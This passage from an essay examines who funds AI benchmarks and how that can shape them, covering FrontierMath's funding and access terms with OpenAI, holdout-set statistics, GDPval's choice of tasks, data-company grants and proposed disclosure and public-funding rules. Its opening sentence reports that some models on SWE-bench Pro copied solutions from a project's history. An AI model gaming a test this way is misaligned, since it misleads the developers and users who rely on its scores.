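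Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's history. It switched to DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. With the new test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 on the index and passed Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Both SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE came from companies, not universities.

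### Who pays, and what they get

Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, and disclosed the funding the following month, when OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then reported that contributors hadn't known about the funding. It suggested that most of them had thought the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

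*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors. It could have told them that an AI company was paying for the work.

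According to *Thinking Machines*, OpenAI and Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to it, the company could still use the problems to choose among versions of a model, which its rivals could not do. No evidence has come out that OpenAI did this.

The holdout set could reveal only a large unfair advantage. For a model that solves 25% of the problems, the standard error is 6.1 points on the 50 holdout problems and 2.7 points on the other 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so an artificial gain of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The holdout set also wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but added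 that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model."

Epoch's later conduct counts in its favor. It published the finding that 42% of the benchmark's problems had errors, which embarrassed both Epoch and OpenAI, and it now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page. Funders also don't always get favorable results. OpenAI paid for and wrote GDPval, but the best model in the original paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

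Esposito and Zhang extend their model to show how a company could influence a test without altering the scores. The company puts effort into raising the weight *ω<sub>j</sub>* of the items its system is good at. It gains more from this when more depends on the result and when the test's builders are easier to influence. In practice the weights are often one or zero, so influence means helping to decide which subjects the test includes. GDPval's tasks, for instance, cover computer work with clear instructions and leave out work that depends on talking to other people. OpenAI states this as a limitation, but starting with such tasks would also be convenient for a company that sells AI for computer work.

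Data companies such as Scale AI, many of whose employees helped write Humanity's Last Exam, have a different interest. They don't need any particular model to score highest, but, as with Terminal-Bench's sponsors, a hard test in the right subject can lead developers to buy more of their data. They also know where to find experts and how to pay them, which most university groups don't.

Data companies such as Snorkel AI also offer grants directly to academics who build benchmarks. A grant can leave the researchers in charge of what to test and who sees the questions, whereas OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Researchers who own the questions and can publish unwelcome results keep most of their independence. They may still hesitate to propose a test that would make the sponsor's product look unnecessary, especially if they hope for another grant.

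Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting a test from contamination and from its sponsors by keeping the live questions secret while disclosing who wrote them, who paid, how the builders checked them and when they will retire old ones. FrontierMath initially kept both its questions and its sponsor secret. The recommended disclosures would have cost almost nothing, and contributors would have known who the sponsor was when deciding whether to take part.

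Esposito and Zhang also want governments to fund benchmarks as they fund other standards of measurement, through institutes independent of the companies they evaluate. This would address the shortage of private money more directly than disclosure rules would. But it would help academics only if the institutes hired or funded them, and a public institute that wrote its own tests could also compete for the same few experts.
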